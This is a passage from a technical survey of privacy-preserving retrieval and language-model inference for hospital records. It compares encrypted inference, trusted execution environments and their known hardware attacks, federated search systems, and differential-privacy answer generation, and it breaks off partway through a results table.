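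Running a model locally is the simplest option, and it doesn't require a data centre. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested open models of 12 and 27 billion parameters on two consumer graphics cards, using retrieval prompts of about 8,000 tokens. ChainSafe's *Privacy in LLMs* makes the usual objection that the most capable models are available only through cloud services, so a hospital that keeps everything in-house has to settle for a weaker one. That may not matter much when the model only has to find an answer in the retrieved notes, but it matters more when the doctor wants the model to reason about a difficult case.

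### What it costs to write an answer under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server run a language model on a prompt it can't read. In Themis, an open-source system by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), the client turns each token of the prompt into a vector, encrypts the vectors and uploads them. The server multiplies them by the model's unencrypted weights and uses polynomials in place of the functions that the encryption scheme, CKKS, can't compute. The client decrypts the result.

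*Cerium* (2025) took 241 seconds on one graphics processor to read a 128-token prompt under encryption with Llama-3-8B, a small open model. This was roughly 12,000 times slower than the 0.02 seconds the same processor took without encryption. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) has the fastest result so far, at 94.5 seconds on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, and 21.6 seconds on eight newer cards.

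Those times cover only reading the prompt. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the whole network for each token. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took less than 100 seconds per token with Llama-3-8B. *ROSETTA* (2026) tested prompts of 512 to 8,000 tokens, which are closer to the lengths retrieval produces, and took 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token, depending on the model and prompt length. At *ROSETTA*'s speeds, a 100-token answer would take between 2 and 11 hours, not counting the time to read the prompt.

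Encryption alone also doesn't prove that the server ran the right model, and Fan and colleagues treat prompt length and running time as public. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) calls fully homomorphic encryption the long-term goal and recommends TEEs for large-scale use today.

### How a trusted execution environment earns the key

A TEE decrypts the notes and runs the model at close to normal speed, but only after the hospital has checked what is running there. Most cloud companies now offer it as a confidential virtual machine, which protects a whole operating system and the programs on it. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An older Intel design, SGX, protects a single program. The process goes roughly like this:

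1. The cloud company starts the virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that it generates internally and never releases, so the host's own software sees only ciphertext.
2. During start-up, the system measures the software by computing a cryptographic hash of it, so any change to the software will show.
3. The hospital asks for proof of what is running. The processor produces a report of the measurements, signed with a key that traces back to one the manufacturer built into the chip. This is remote attestation.
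4. The hospital, or a checking service it trusts, verifies the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved software.
5. If they match, the hospital releases the key that decrypts its notes. If they don't, the notes stay encrypted.

Large language models also need graphics processors, and the protected area can include Nvidia's recent ones. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the extra check. The virtual machine sends the graphics processor a fresh random number, and the processor returns a signed report that includes it, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The virtual machine then confirms that Nvidia hasn't revoked the certificates and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. After that, the main processor and the graphics processor encrypt everything they send each other.

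How much protected hardware covers depends on the chip's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted and doesn't protect the direct links between graphics processors. Its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

The owner also has to decide which software gets the key. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software many cloud companies use to manage programs, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its contents. EnclaveX therefore measures the application separately, gives the key only to it, and disables the tools that copy the application's memory.

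Estimates of the slowdown vary, but all are far smaller than a factor of 12,000. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on an H100. Schambach and colleagues used a newer H200 and found that the time between tokens grew by 35% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 74% with one. Part of the overhead comes from encrypting data between the chips and starting each calculation. This part takes up a larger share of the time when the calculations are fast, which may explain some of the difference. The slowdown is smaller for long prompts. The delay before the first token grew by 38% for a 32-token prompt but only 11% for one of 1,024 tokens.

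Chrapek and colleagues also put a document database and three search methods inside Intel TDX, and the searches ran 6% to 7% slower. So a TEE can run the search as well as the model, at least while the index fits in protected memory.

### Onyx: hiding the disk reads

Larger indices usually sit on a disk outside the TEE, where the operator can log every read. Onyx, by Rathee and colleagues, runs the search inside a TEE and keeps the index on disk in oblivious RAM to hide which records it reads.

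Compass, an earlier system that combines graph search with oblivious RAM, could in principle run inside a TEE too. But it is designed to limit round trips over a network, so it fetches large blocks of data, which overloads a disk. Onyx fetches smaller blocks by keeping each vector at three levels of detail. It keeps very rough copies of all the vectors in protected memory and uses them to choose which records to visit in the graph. At each record, it fetches the record's links and a better copy of its vector. It then uses the better copies to discard most of the candidates and fetches full vectors only for the rest. On 8.8 million web passages, Onyx moved a fifth as much data as a standard disk-based search, with 5% more reads. As in Compass, the number of reads is fixed in advance.

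Across four collections, Onyx had 2.3 to 12.3 times lower latency than Compass inside a TEE and cost 1.7 to 9.9 times less. The table shows the paper's main figures for both systems finding 90% of the true top ten results.

| System | Vectors | Time per search | Searches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass inside a TEE | 20 million | About 160 ms | About 50 |
| Onyx | 20 million | 12 ms | About 70 |

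Compass needed at least four processor cores and eight units of disk to do this, while Onyx needed one of each. The original version of Compass, which runs the search on the client's machine, takes more than a second to search 10 million vectors.

Rathee and colleagues also report that Onyx answers over 8 million searches per dollar, against about 100 for the original Compass. That figure assumes a server that is never idle. At the paper's prices, one core, 4 GB of memory and one unit of disk cost

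$$\$12.20 + 4 \times \$1.20 + \$6.75 = \$23.75 \text{ per month}$$

Seventy searches a second for a month is about 180 million searches. At $23.75 a month, that is 7.6 million searches per dollar, which is close to the reported figure. A hospital that makes 1,000 searches a day would get only about 1,300 per dollar, but its bill would still be $23.75 a month, so cost is hardly an obstacle.

Like Compass, Onyx returns only IDs, so the hospital still needs a private way to fetch the text.

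### What companies sell, and what customers have to trust

Meta, Microsoft and Google are building confidential services for language models, according to *OTRO* (2026). Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added one to its Model Vault product on 16 September 2026. The service runs Cohere's models on a confidential virtual machine with Nvidia graphics processors, at no extra charge, Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Cohere says neither it nor the cloud provider can read the customer's data. Software on the customer's premises checks the attestation and encrypts each request before anything is sent.

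The hospital could also run the provider's model at its own site. NVIDIA has published a design in which the model arrives encrypted and runs only on hardware that passes attestation. The notes never leave the hospital, and the TEE mainly hides the model's weights from the hospital. *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (Gillin, 2026) describes a product of this kind, DataEnclave, which can run in a customer's data centre with no outside connection. The model's developer and the customer each keep their own keys. This removes part of the objection to local models, if the developer agrees to supply the model and the hospital can afford the hardware.

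A customer of a hosted service still has to trust several parties. Cohere's *Security Model* names the makers of the processors, their firmware, and Intel Trust Authority, a service that checks attestation reports. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the customer's own software checks the evidence on AMD machines, whereas Intel's service checks it on Intel TDX machines, so Intel both makes the processor and decides whether the evidence is good. Cohere supplies the customer's checking software, so a careful customer would want to inspect that too.

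Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. A server that copied every prompt to a log would pass the check if its measurement were on the approved list. Someone independent has to read the source code, build it, and confirm that the build has the same measurement as the program in the TEE. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can do this. Until then, customers have to trust Cohere about what the approved program does with their prompts.

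Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens only when the machine starts or with every request. Cohere says each answer comes with an attestation report.

By design, the operator of Cohere's service can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they go to. It can also shut the service down. Model Vault protects only the model's part of the work, so a hospital also needs somewhere safe to run its search.

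### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

In September 2025, KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack on the memory encryption of Intel and AMD servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that a similar attack works on servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Both attacks place a small device between the processor and its memory.

| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | September 2025 | October 2025 |
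| Access required | The server's motherboard | The server's hardware and control of its operating system |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 (older) | DDR5 (current) |
| Protection affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's through forged attestation |

TEE.fail shows how a physical attack can deceive a remote customer. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. An attacker with a stolen key can sign a report for any computer, including an unprotected one. The researchers also ran a language-model application outside any TEE while it passed Nvidia's attestation. A hospital that ran every check on such a system would see a valid signature and the right measurements, and would release its key to an unprotected machine.

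In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope despite the research. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same view, and that Intel can't fix its current processors with an update because the weakness is in the memory encryption hardware. Server chips use weaker memory encryption than Intel's earlier desktop version, and this change allowed makers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

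The chip makers' position is reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre's physical security. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, who has easy access to the hardware. KU Leuven says that maintenance staff or a government conducting surveillance, for example, could carry out its attack without leaving a trace. Cohere's documents exclude attacks that need "deep physical access", such as invasive chip probing. Those examples suggest a specialist laboratory, but Chuang and colleagues built their device with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts.

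TEEs still keep protected memory unreadable to administrators who work only through software and to intruders who break into the host over the internet. A hospital's risk therefore depends heavily on whose building the server is in. Some services now try to verify the server's location by checking that it is in a known data centre or by accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. These checks would make a key stolen from another machine much less useful.

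### The leaks that designs leave out

A program in a TEE can also leak information through side channels, such as its timing, power use or the order in which it accesses memory. Yaluhin, whose July 2026 review found no design confidential from question to answer, also found that every scheme surveyed ignores the side channels it is most exposed to. This is a particular problem for TEEs because their security depends on hardware rather than a mathematical proof.

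Onyx's proof, for example, covers what the operator learns from the disk and assumes that the TEE works perfectly. Rathee and colleagues leave out side channels, physical attacks, forged attestation, and the pattern of reads within protected memory. They argue, reasonably, that better processors could fix those problems, whereas no processor can hide reads from a disk outside it. But a search inside protected memory follows the same kind of path through the graph. They cite earlier research showing that someone who sees only which page of memory an HNSW search touches can infer which vectors it fetched from that page, so an operator who could observe memory at that level wouldn't need the disk log.

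Generating the answer can leak information in similar ways. Before the model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens by looking up pieces of words in a table, and the pattern of table entries it accesses can reveal the words. *OTRO* uses oblivious RAM to hide those lookups.

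## Can institutions search one another's records without pooling them?

Each collection discussed so far has had a single owner. Five hospitals may want to search one another's notes on a rare disease but be unable or unwilling to pool them, because of privacy law or their own caution. In federated retrieval, each hospital keeps its own index, and a server called the coordinator sends questions to the hospitals and combines their results.

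Suppose a doctor asks whether any patient with the disease has bled while on warfarin.

1. The coordinator chooses which hospitals to ask. It may hold a profile of each one, such as the average of its embeddings, which left the hospital in advance. The question now goes to every hospital it picks.
2. Each of those hospitals searches its own index. Nothing leaves at this step.
3. Each hospital sends its best passages to the coordinator, usually with their scores.
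4. The coordinator merges the lists and keeps the best few passages.
5. A language model reads those passages and writes the answer, which goes to the doctor.

Storing notes locally doesn't keep them all secret. Most never leave the hospital, but each hospital sends the coordinator readable copies of the ones that best match the question, and many more of them than the model needs. In RAGRoute, a system from 2025, each collection returns 50 passages and the coordinator keeps 15 in total. With four hospitals, it would receive 200 and discard 185.

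### Choosing whom to ask

The simplest coordinator sends each question to every hospital. It can't miss a relevant one, but every hospital has to run a search and sees the question. If the question names a patient, hospitals that have never treated that person learn something about them.

RAGRoute is designed to search only the collections useful for a given query. In *Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing*, Dhasade, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) first measured how unevenly four public medical collections contribute to answers. For 89% of one set of exam questions, at least one of the best 15 passages came from StatPearls, a clinical reference work. For another set of questions, based on research abstracts, a collection of textbooks was mostly irrelevant.

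The router is a small neural network that estimates how likely each collection is to help answer a question. Its inputs are the question's embedding, the collection's average embedding and a label for the collection. The coordinator creates most of the training examples by sending practice questions to every collection and reranking all the results together. A collection counts as useful for a question if at least one of its passages ranks in the top 15. The hospitals would therefore have to hand over passages for every practice question before the router could reduce their work.

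Across three benchmarks, RAGRoute cut traffic by up to 81% and response time by up to 53%, while matching the accuracy of querying every collection. Most of the time saved came from having fewer passages to rerank. At best, the router found 90% of the useful collections. Missing one may not matter for an exam question if another collection contains the same fact, but for a rare disease, the missed collection could hold the only record of a matching patient.

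One of the tests also made routing easier than it would be among hospitals, because it divided Wikipedia into ten clusters by topic, which gave each cluster a distinctive average. Five general hospitals would all have cardiology notes, maternity notes and so on, so their averages would probably be close together.

RAGRoute has had mixed results as a comparison method in later papers. In *FedMosaic* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it scored below a simple passage-sharing baseline on seven of eight question sets. In *FD-RAG* (Gao, Yang and Li, 2026), it beat C-FedRAG, which relies on protected hardware, on all three question sets.

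### Merging scores from different models

If every hospital uses the same embedding model and exact search, querying all of them finds the same passages as searching a pooled index. A passage in the pooled top ten has at most nine passages ranked above it overall, so it has at most nine above it at its own hospital, which will therefore return it in its top ten. The coordinator can then sort all the results by score.

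Hospitals that chose their software separately will often have different models, so their scores aren't comparable. In this invented example, hospital A's model gives nearly all medical text a high score, while hospital B's rarely gives a score above 0.7.

| Passage | Hospital | Score from its own model | Score from a shared reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| General leaflet on bleeding | A | 0.89 | 0.30 |
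| Warfarin dosing in another disease | A | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Same disease, bled while on warfarin | B | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Same disease, bled after surgery | B | 0.55 | 0.80 |

If the coordinator keeps the two passages with the highest original scores, it gets both of A's and misses the case the doctor needs. If it takes one passage from each hospital in turn, it gets that case and the leaflet.

Many systems merge ranked lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and gives the passage in position $r$ of each list $1/(60+r)$ points. A document that appears in several lists gets the sum of its points. But Lim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federated Vector Retrieval across Heterogeneous VectorDBs* that when the collections have no documents in common, this amounts to taking one passage from each list in turn. The system in *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval*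 (Stripelis, Foley and colleagues, 2026) merges eight passages from four collections this way. By its formula, four passages tie for first place and four for second, so each collection supplies exactly two of the eight, however irrelevant they are.

A reranker avoids the problem by reading the question together with each passage and scoring all the passages on one scale. It normally runs at the coordinator, which therefore needs the passages' text. In FedMosaic, each institution instead runs its own copy of the same reranker and sends the scores without the passages.

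Another approach is to convert vectors from one model's space to another's. In Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), *FedBridge*, both models embed the same small set of public texts, and the software looks for the matrix $T_i$ that brings the two sets of vectors closest together:

$$\min_{T_i} \sum_{o} \lVert M_i(o)\,T_i - M_q(o) \rVert^2$$

Here $M_i(o)$ is the embedding of public text $o$ produced by institution $i$'s model, and $M_q(o)$ is the embedding of the same text produced by the model used for the question. The preparation takes seconds and requires no private documents.

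Lim and colleagues use a larger converter, HVMap, which they trained on 2.5 million public texts. It converts the question into each database's space, then converts the returned vectors so that it can score every passage in both spaces. With two databases, they give the score from the passage's original space 70% of the weight because conversion introduces errors.

HVMap's recall@10 was significantly better than that of a pooled index in three of 18 combinations of datasets and models, significantly worse in two and not significantly different in the other 13. The pooled index was built by re-embedding one database with the other's model. HVMap also did almost equally well when all the relevant documents were in one database, a case in which taking results from each database in turn fails.

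HVMap needed a four-layer network for this. A single layer did about as well as an untrained converter, which casts some doubt on FedBridge's single matrix. However, Lim and colleagues didn't test FedBridge, and they trained their converter differently.

HVMap is designed to make databases compatible rather than to protect privacy, and converting vectors between models can weaken privacy. A coordinator with a converter already has the kind of map between models that the *ALGEN* inversion attack has to learn. The coordinator also receives the vectors of the best passages during HVMap's ranking step, so it could convert them into a space for which a trained inversion model exists and try to recover the text.

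### Sending passages into protected hardware

The most direct way to protect the passages is to keep the coordinator's operator from reading them. *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Client Selection for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shams Saryazd and Gandomi, 2026) reports that C-FedRAG (2024) runs both the coordination and the language model in a confidential-computing environment.

Stripelis and colleagues at Flower Labs published a similar system in March 2026. Their coordinator runs in a TEE and sends each question to every verified institution. The team tried three ways of writing the answer, using four public medical collections totaling about 54 million passages.

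| Who writes the answer | PubMedQA | BioASQ | MedQA | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model in the coordinator's TEE | 32% | 81% | 39% | 43–44 s |
| The same model, with a hint from an outside model | 45% | 83% | 57% | 45–48 s |
| Large model in a second TEE | 47% | 82% | 78% | 25–26 s |

The large model was faster because it ran on a graphics processor, while the small one ran on ordinary processors.

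These scores are a poor measure of the search. The paper includes no test with a pooled index or without documents, so the gains may come mostly from knowledge already in the larger models. PubMedQA answers are yes, no or maybe, and 47% is a poor score. Always answering yes would be right for 58% of the first 100 of these questions, which Shams Saryazd and Gandomi used in their own tests.

The outside model, Amazon's Nova Micro, answers the question itself, and the small model reads that answer alongside the passages. Stripelis and colleagues say this doesn't compromise confidentiality. But the outside company must at least see the question, and a question about a named patient can be as sensitive as a note.

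The TEE also doesn't hide the question from the institutions that run the search, or the answer from the person who asked. If a doctor at one hospital isn't allowed to read another hospital's notes, the system needs a rule for what the answer can contain. The design assumes that the hardware works and doesn't account for side channels.

### Sending summaries or question–answer pairs

A hospital can also remove identifying details before sharing anything. In *HyFedRAG* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each hospital finds records of patients similar to a published case, and a language model on its own machines summarises them. Software masks names and other identifiers, and the hospital sends only the summary to the central server. The hospitals can store their data as text, database tables or a knowledge graph, which records facts as links between things.

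Search quality varied widely with the format of the records. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the first relevant patient, was 0.40 for text, 0.23 for tables and 0.10 for the graph. Qian and colleagues report that HyFedRAG beats "centralized" systems, but those were other search methods with scores taken from a public leaderboard. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether HyFedRAG does better or worse than a pooled index of the same records, or by how much.

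The evidence for privacy is even weaker. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the summaries for privacy, and the masked versions scored higher. But nobody tried to identify patients from the masked summaries, and a rare disease can make a patient identifiable even without a name.

FD-RAG is designed for small devices that each hold some documents. Software on each device groups related passages, and a small language model writes questions and answers about each group. The device uploads these question–answer pairs and keeps the documents. Gao and colleagues present the system as decentralised, but a server pools the pairs from all the devices.

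When a question closely matches a stored one, the system returns the stored answer without running a language model. For other questions, it uses the best-matching question-answer pairs to help find the right passages. If every device downloaded the pool of pairs, users' questions wouldn't have to leave their devices. However, each institution discloses facts from its documents before anyone has asked about them.

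To protect the pairs, FD-RAG replaces sensitive names at random. Each true name goes into a list with four similar ones, and at the default setting of ε = 1 the true name survives with probability

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 4} \approx 0.40$$

while each of the other four has a probability of about 0.15. Gao and colleagues then asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to recover the original names. The table gives averages over three question sets.

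| What devices share | Names recovered | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 92.4% | 53.9% |
| Pairs with random replacements | 8.8% | 53.0% |
| Pairs with labels such as "person" in place of names | 3.4% | 48.2% |

The risk is higher than 8.8%. If the true name survives 40% of the time, an attacker who assumed every name was true would be right 40% of the time. At ε = 2, that attacker would be right 65% of the time, but the reported attack recovered only 14.3%, so the attacking model apparently did worse than this simple guess.

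The guarantee also covers only the choice among the five names on a list, not the rest of each pair, which might give a patient's age, diagnosis and treatment.

FD-RAG's tests give a rough idea of how much splitting a collection lowers accuracy. When one device held every document that a question needed, the system answered 68.2%, 59.2% and 38.0% of questions correctly on the three sets. With the documents spread over five devices and no sharing, accuracy fell to 61.2%, 56.7% and 32.8%. Sharing pairs raised it to 64.5%, 58.9% and 35.7%, recovering between about 47% and 88% of the loss.

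### Sending model adapters

FedMosaic sends no text. Each institution turns its documents into adapters, small sets of numbers that change how a language model behaves when added to its weights. The institution groups related documents, about five to ten at a time, has a language model rewrite them and write questions and answers about them, and trains one adapter per group on the results. It also learns a mask for each document, a list of ones and zeros that selects the parts of the adapter most useful for that document.

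When a question arrives, every institution searches its own documents and sends the server the masks and relevance scores of the best matches. The server picks high-scoring documents whose masks overlap little, because adapters that change the same parts of the model interfere with one another. It then requests the adapters for those documents, combines them and uses the altered model to answer the question. Every institution needs the same base model as the server, so in practice the model's weights must be downloadable.

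FedMosaic had the highest score on all eight question sets in Liang and colleagues' main tests. On questions that compare two subjects, its word-overlap score was 0.53, against 0.30 for the better of two systems that send passages without routing. Liang and colleagues also tested SAGE, the method that replaces private records with synthetic ones, and its full version scored 53% lower than FedMosaic on average. Grouping documents cut FedMosaic's traffic by 91% compared with sending a separate adapter for each one.

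An adapter can still memorise text. Liang and colleagues ran two kinds of extraction attack on 300 sensitive samples. One targets specific details, and the other gives the model the start of a text and lets it continue. The table gives the average counts.

| Attack | Result | Sending passages | FedMosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Prompts that revealed the target details | 138.9 | 0 |
| Targeted | Pieces of target information revealed | 102.2 | 0 |
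| Text continuation | Prompts that revealed the target details | 52.9 | 44.0 |
| Text continuation | Pieces of target information revealed | 46.7 | 29.5 |

The targeted attack failed completely, but the number of prompts that succeeded in the continuation attack was only 17% lower than against passages. The continuation attack requires some knowledge of the training text, which a stranger may not have. Liang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the rewriting step, which can leave out details such as email addresses.

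These attacks also relied only on prompting the finished model. The server has the adapters themselves, so it can test them one at a time with as many questions as it likes. Each adapter is meant to make the model answer questions about a few documents, so a server trying to learn their contents could start by asking the model about them.

### Sending facts from a knowledge graph

Two hospitals may hold facts that mean little separately but answer a question when combined. One might have recorded that a patient took a certain drug, and the other that the drug interacts with warfarin. In *Federated Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (October 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues search knowledge graphs held by separate institutions for such connections.

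FedGRAG divides each institution's graph into clusters and gives the server the centre of each. These centres give a more detailed profile than RAGRoute's single average. The server links similar centres across institutions and passes relevance along the links, so it can pick an institution whose records don't resemble the question but do resemble other relevant records.

With ten institutions, the table shows how often the first two it chose included at least one with evidence for the answer.

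| Question set | Random choice | Closest average | FedGRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31.6% | 42.4% | 66.7% |
| MuSiQue | 13.2% | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| 2Wiki | 33.4% | 26.9% | 45.9% |

This works much better than matching averages, but on 2Wiki more than half of the questions still reached no institution that could help. With five institutions, FedGRAG's answers on HotpotQA scored 76 out of 100 for word overlap, compared with 67 for FedMosaic and 48 for C-FedRAG.

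Each chosen institution extracts the relevant part of its graph and sends it as vectors, along with the pattern of links and a list of the words used. The server decodes these back into facts. Wang and colleagues accurately call this "controlled disclosure", since the server can read everything it receives but doesn't get the rest of the graph. They didn't run an attack to test what else the vectors or cluster centres might reveal.

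Most of these systems also reveal the question to every institution they query. FRAG, another system in Wang and colleagues' comparison, is an exception. It uses homomorphic encryption to protect both the question's vector and the stored vectors.

### Protecting the training and the profiles

FedE4RAG protects an earlier stage, the training of the embedding model used for search. Hospitals could get a better model by training it on all their notes, but that would normally require pooling them. As Shams Saryazd and Gandomi describe it, FedE4RAG trains the model across institutions and uses homomorphic encryption to protect the model information they exchange. If the institutions all ended up with the same model, their search scores would also be comparable. But this encryption doesn't hide the passages that a hospital later returns for a question.

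In Wang and colleagues' tests with five institutions, FedE4RAG scored lower than C-FedRAG on HotpotQA (39 against 48) but higher on the other two question sets. These scores measure answer quality and don't test the encryption.

PACS-FedRAG, a system Shams Saryazd and Gandomi released in November 2026, protects the profiles used for choosing institutions. It adds noise to each institution's average embedding to make it differentially private. The choice also depends on how useful and how fast each institution has been, and the system occasionally favours ones it has seldom queried.

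An average needs little noise if it covers many passages. With $n$ vectors of length 1, replacing one moves the average by at most $2/n$, which is 0.005 for the roughly 400 passages that each simulated institution held. At ε = 4, the noise added to each of the average's 384 numbers had a standard deviation of about 0.0054. A hospital with 400,000 passages would need about a thousandth as much noise for the same guarantee. But the guarantee covers a single passage, so a patient whose notes fill 50 passages gets much less protection.

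PACS-FedRAG sends each question to three of ten institutions, so 70% fewer institutions see it than if it went to all ten. Choosing three at random would give the same reduction. The three institutions still see the question, and the coordinator still reads the passages they return.

Shams Saryazd and Gandomi say their tests don't show whether answer quality is maintained when fewer institutions are searched. The system answered 28.7% of questions correctly whether it searched three selected institutions or all ten, and 29.3% when it searched three at random. Always choosing the first option would have scored 64.5%. The search of three selected institutions found 37.2% of the eight passages chosen by a full search. But rank fusion tied the top passages from all ten institutions, and the full search always took one each from the same eight. Three institutions could therefore supply at most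 three of the eight passages, or 37.5%, whatever the question.

### Who stood in for the hospitals

All of the tests above used public data to imitate separate institutions. None used private records held by real ones.

| System | What stood in for the institutions | Comparison with a pooled index |
|---|---|---|
| RAGRoute | Four medical collections, ten clusters of Wikipedia, and 13 mixed collections | In effect, on the medical questions |
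| HVMap | Collections split at random, and separate finance, biomedical and science collections | Yes |
| Flower Labs' system | Four medical collections | No |
| HyFedRAG | Published patient cases in three formats | No |
| FD-RAG | Question sets split over five clients | Close: one device held all the documents a question needed |
| FedMosaic | Question sets split by topic | No |
| FedGRAG | Question sets split over 5 to 20 clients | No |
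| PACS-FedRAG | Two medical collections split over ten clients | No |

RAGRoute's medical test is useful evidence here because all four collections used the same embedding model and exact search, so querying all of them could find anything a pooled index would.

How a test splits data among institutions can determine which method appears to work well. A random split makes the institutions nearly interchangeable, so a router has few differences to learn, while a split by topic makes routing easy. PACS-FedRAG's test assigned passages to institutions by a fixed formula, which could put two halves of one document at different institutions. Real hospitals' records would cover many of the same subjects, but each hospital would have its own writing style and keep the notes from a patient's stay together.

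## Can answers be made to reveal almost nothing about any single record?

A hospital might let outside researchers ask what its patients' notes have in common, as long as the answers don't expose any one patient. Permissions and filters can't guarantee this. In the earlier example, two counts of a ward's HIV patients, each harmless alone, revealed a new patient's diagnosis when compared. Differential privacy limits this kind of inference by adding randomness to the answers.

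Protecting a count is easy because one patient changes it by at most one. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1 (a random number that falls between −2 and 2 about 86% of the time) therefore gives the answer an ε of 1. A researcher who thought the new patient had a 50% chance of having HIV could then become at most 73% sure of it. A paragraph is harder to protect because it contains no single number to add noise to.

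### A noisy vote on every word

Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, use voting to limit what an answer reveals about any single record. Their system divides the retrieved records among many copies of the language model. Each copy receives the question, its own records and the answer so far, then proposes the next word. The system counts the proposals, adds noise to the counts and outputs the winning word, then repeats the process for the next word.

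Suppose that 24 of 30 copies propose "warfarin" and six propose "heparin". Swapping one record for another can change only one copy's vote, which lowers one count by one and raises another by one. The counts change by at most two in total, so adding Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each is enough for ε-differential privacy. The table shows the chance that noise makes the less popular word win, both in this vote and in one where five copies split three to two.

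| ε for this word | Noise scale | 24 votes to 6 | 3 votes to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 29% | 49% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.03% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.2 | Practically zero | 1.2% |

At ε = 1, the large vote almost always gives the right word, while the small one is little better than a coin toss. The method therefore needs many records that support the same answer.

A real vote also has far more than two candidates. OPT, one of the models Koga and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. With noise of scale 2 on every count, some token with no votes would typically reach about 21, nearly level with "warfarin". The system therefore considers only the most popular candidates, which requires a slightly weaker guarantee with an extra term, δ. If a given set of answers has probability $p$ with one collection and $p'$ with another that differs by one record, then

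$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} p' + \delta$$

A system that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy this inequality, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

### How quickly the budget goes

Writing 50 words takes 50 votes, often using the same records. Under basic composition the ε values add up, so at ε = 1 per word the whole answer has an ε of 50. One record could make an answer about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely, which is effectively no protection. By comparison, the factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10.

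Privacy is much weaker at ε = 10 than at ε = 1. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a particular person's note is in the collection. Seeing an answer can raise that estimate to at most 0.27% at ε = 1 and at most 96% at ε = 10.

Spreading a total ε of 10 over 50 words leaves 0.2 for each, and even the 24-to-6 vote would then pick the wrong word 16% of the time. More careful accounting helps only a little. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) calculates that 100 outputs at ε = 1 each add up to a total ε of about 83.5 under the best general method, instead of 100. The saving nearly disappears when each output has an ε of 3 or more.

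### Choosing the records privately

The choice of records can leak information too. If the system uses the 60 best matches and someone deletes the third, records 4 to 60 move up one place and record 61 enters the list. Suppose each of the 30 copies reads two records, in order of rank. The deletion then changes what 29 of the copies read, so noise designed to hide one changed vote is no longer enough.

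Koga and colleagues avoid this by shuffling the chosen records before distributing them. When a record is deleted, its replacement can take the same place in the shuffle, so only one copy's input changes.

DP-RAG, a system that Grislain (2024), in *RAG with Differential Privacy*, describes, instead sets a private cut-off for relevance. If $n(\tau)$ records score above the cut-off $\tau$, the system picks $\tau$ at random with probability proportional to

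$$\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\,|n(\tau) - k|}{2}\right)$$

The system is therefore more likely to choose a cut-off that admits about $k$ records. At ε = 1, a cut-off that admits ten too many is only 0.7% as likely to be chosen as one that admits exactly $k$. Deleting a record changes $n(\tau)$, the number of records admitted, by at most one, so it hardly affects the choice. Once the system has fixed the cut-off, each record passes or fails on its own score.

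The chosen records also have to stay hidden. Many retrieval systems show their sources, but Zhang points out that displaying an identifiable record breaks the guarantee at any ε, because the record could not have appeared if it weren't in the collection. Similarity scores need separate protection, which is the subject of *ScoreShield* (2026).

### Paying only when the records change the word

Koga and colleagues' basic voting system often ran out of privacy budget before it reached the answer. Asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, it wrote "The Great Gatsby is a" and stopped. The model could have written most of those words without the records, by copying the title from the question.

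The improved version, DPSparseVoteRAG, adds a copy of the model that proposes each word without seeing any records. The system then makes a noisy check of whether at least half of the voters chose the same word. If the check passes, it publishes that word. Otherwise, it holds a private vote. The sparse vector technique makes the total privacy loss depend only on the number of private votes, however many checks the system makes.

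The tests used 100 questions from each of two public sets, with Wikipedia passages standing in for private records. Each of the 30 to 50 voters had one passage, and δ was 0.0001. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained a correct answer, at the best settings for each budget.

| Questions and model | Vote on every word, ε = 10 | Vote when needed, ε = 5 | Vote when needed, ε = 10 | Vote when needed, ε = 40 |
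|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, OPT-1.3B | 49 | 48 | 57 | 61 |
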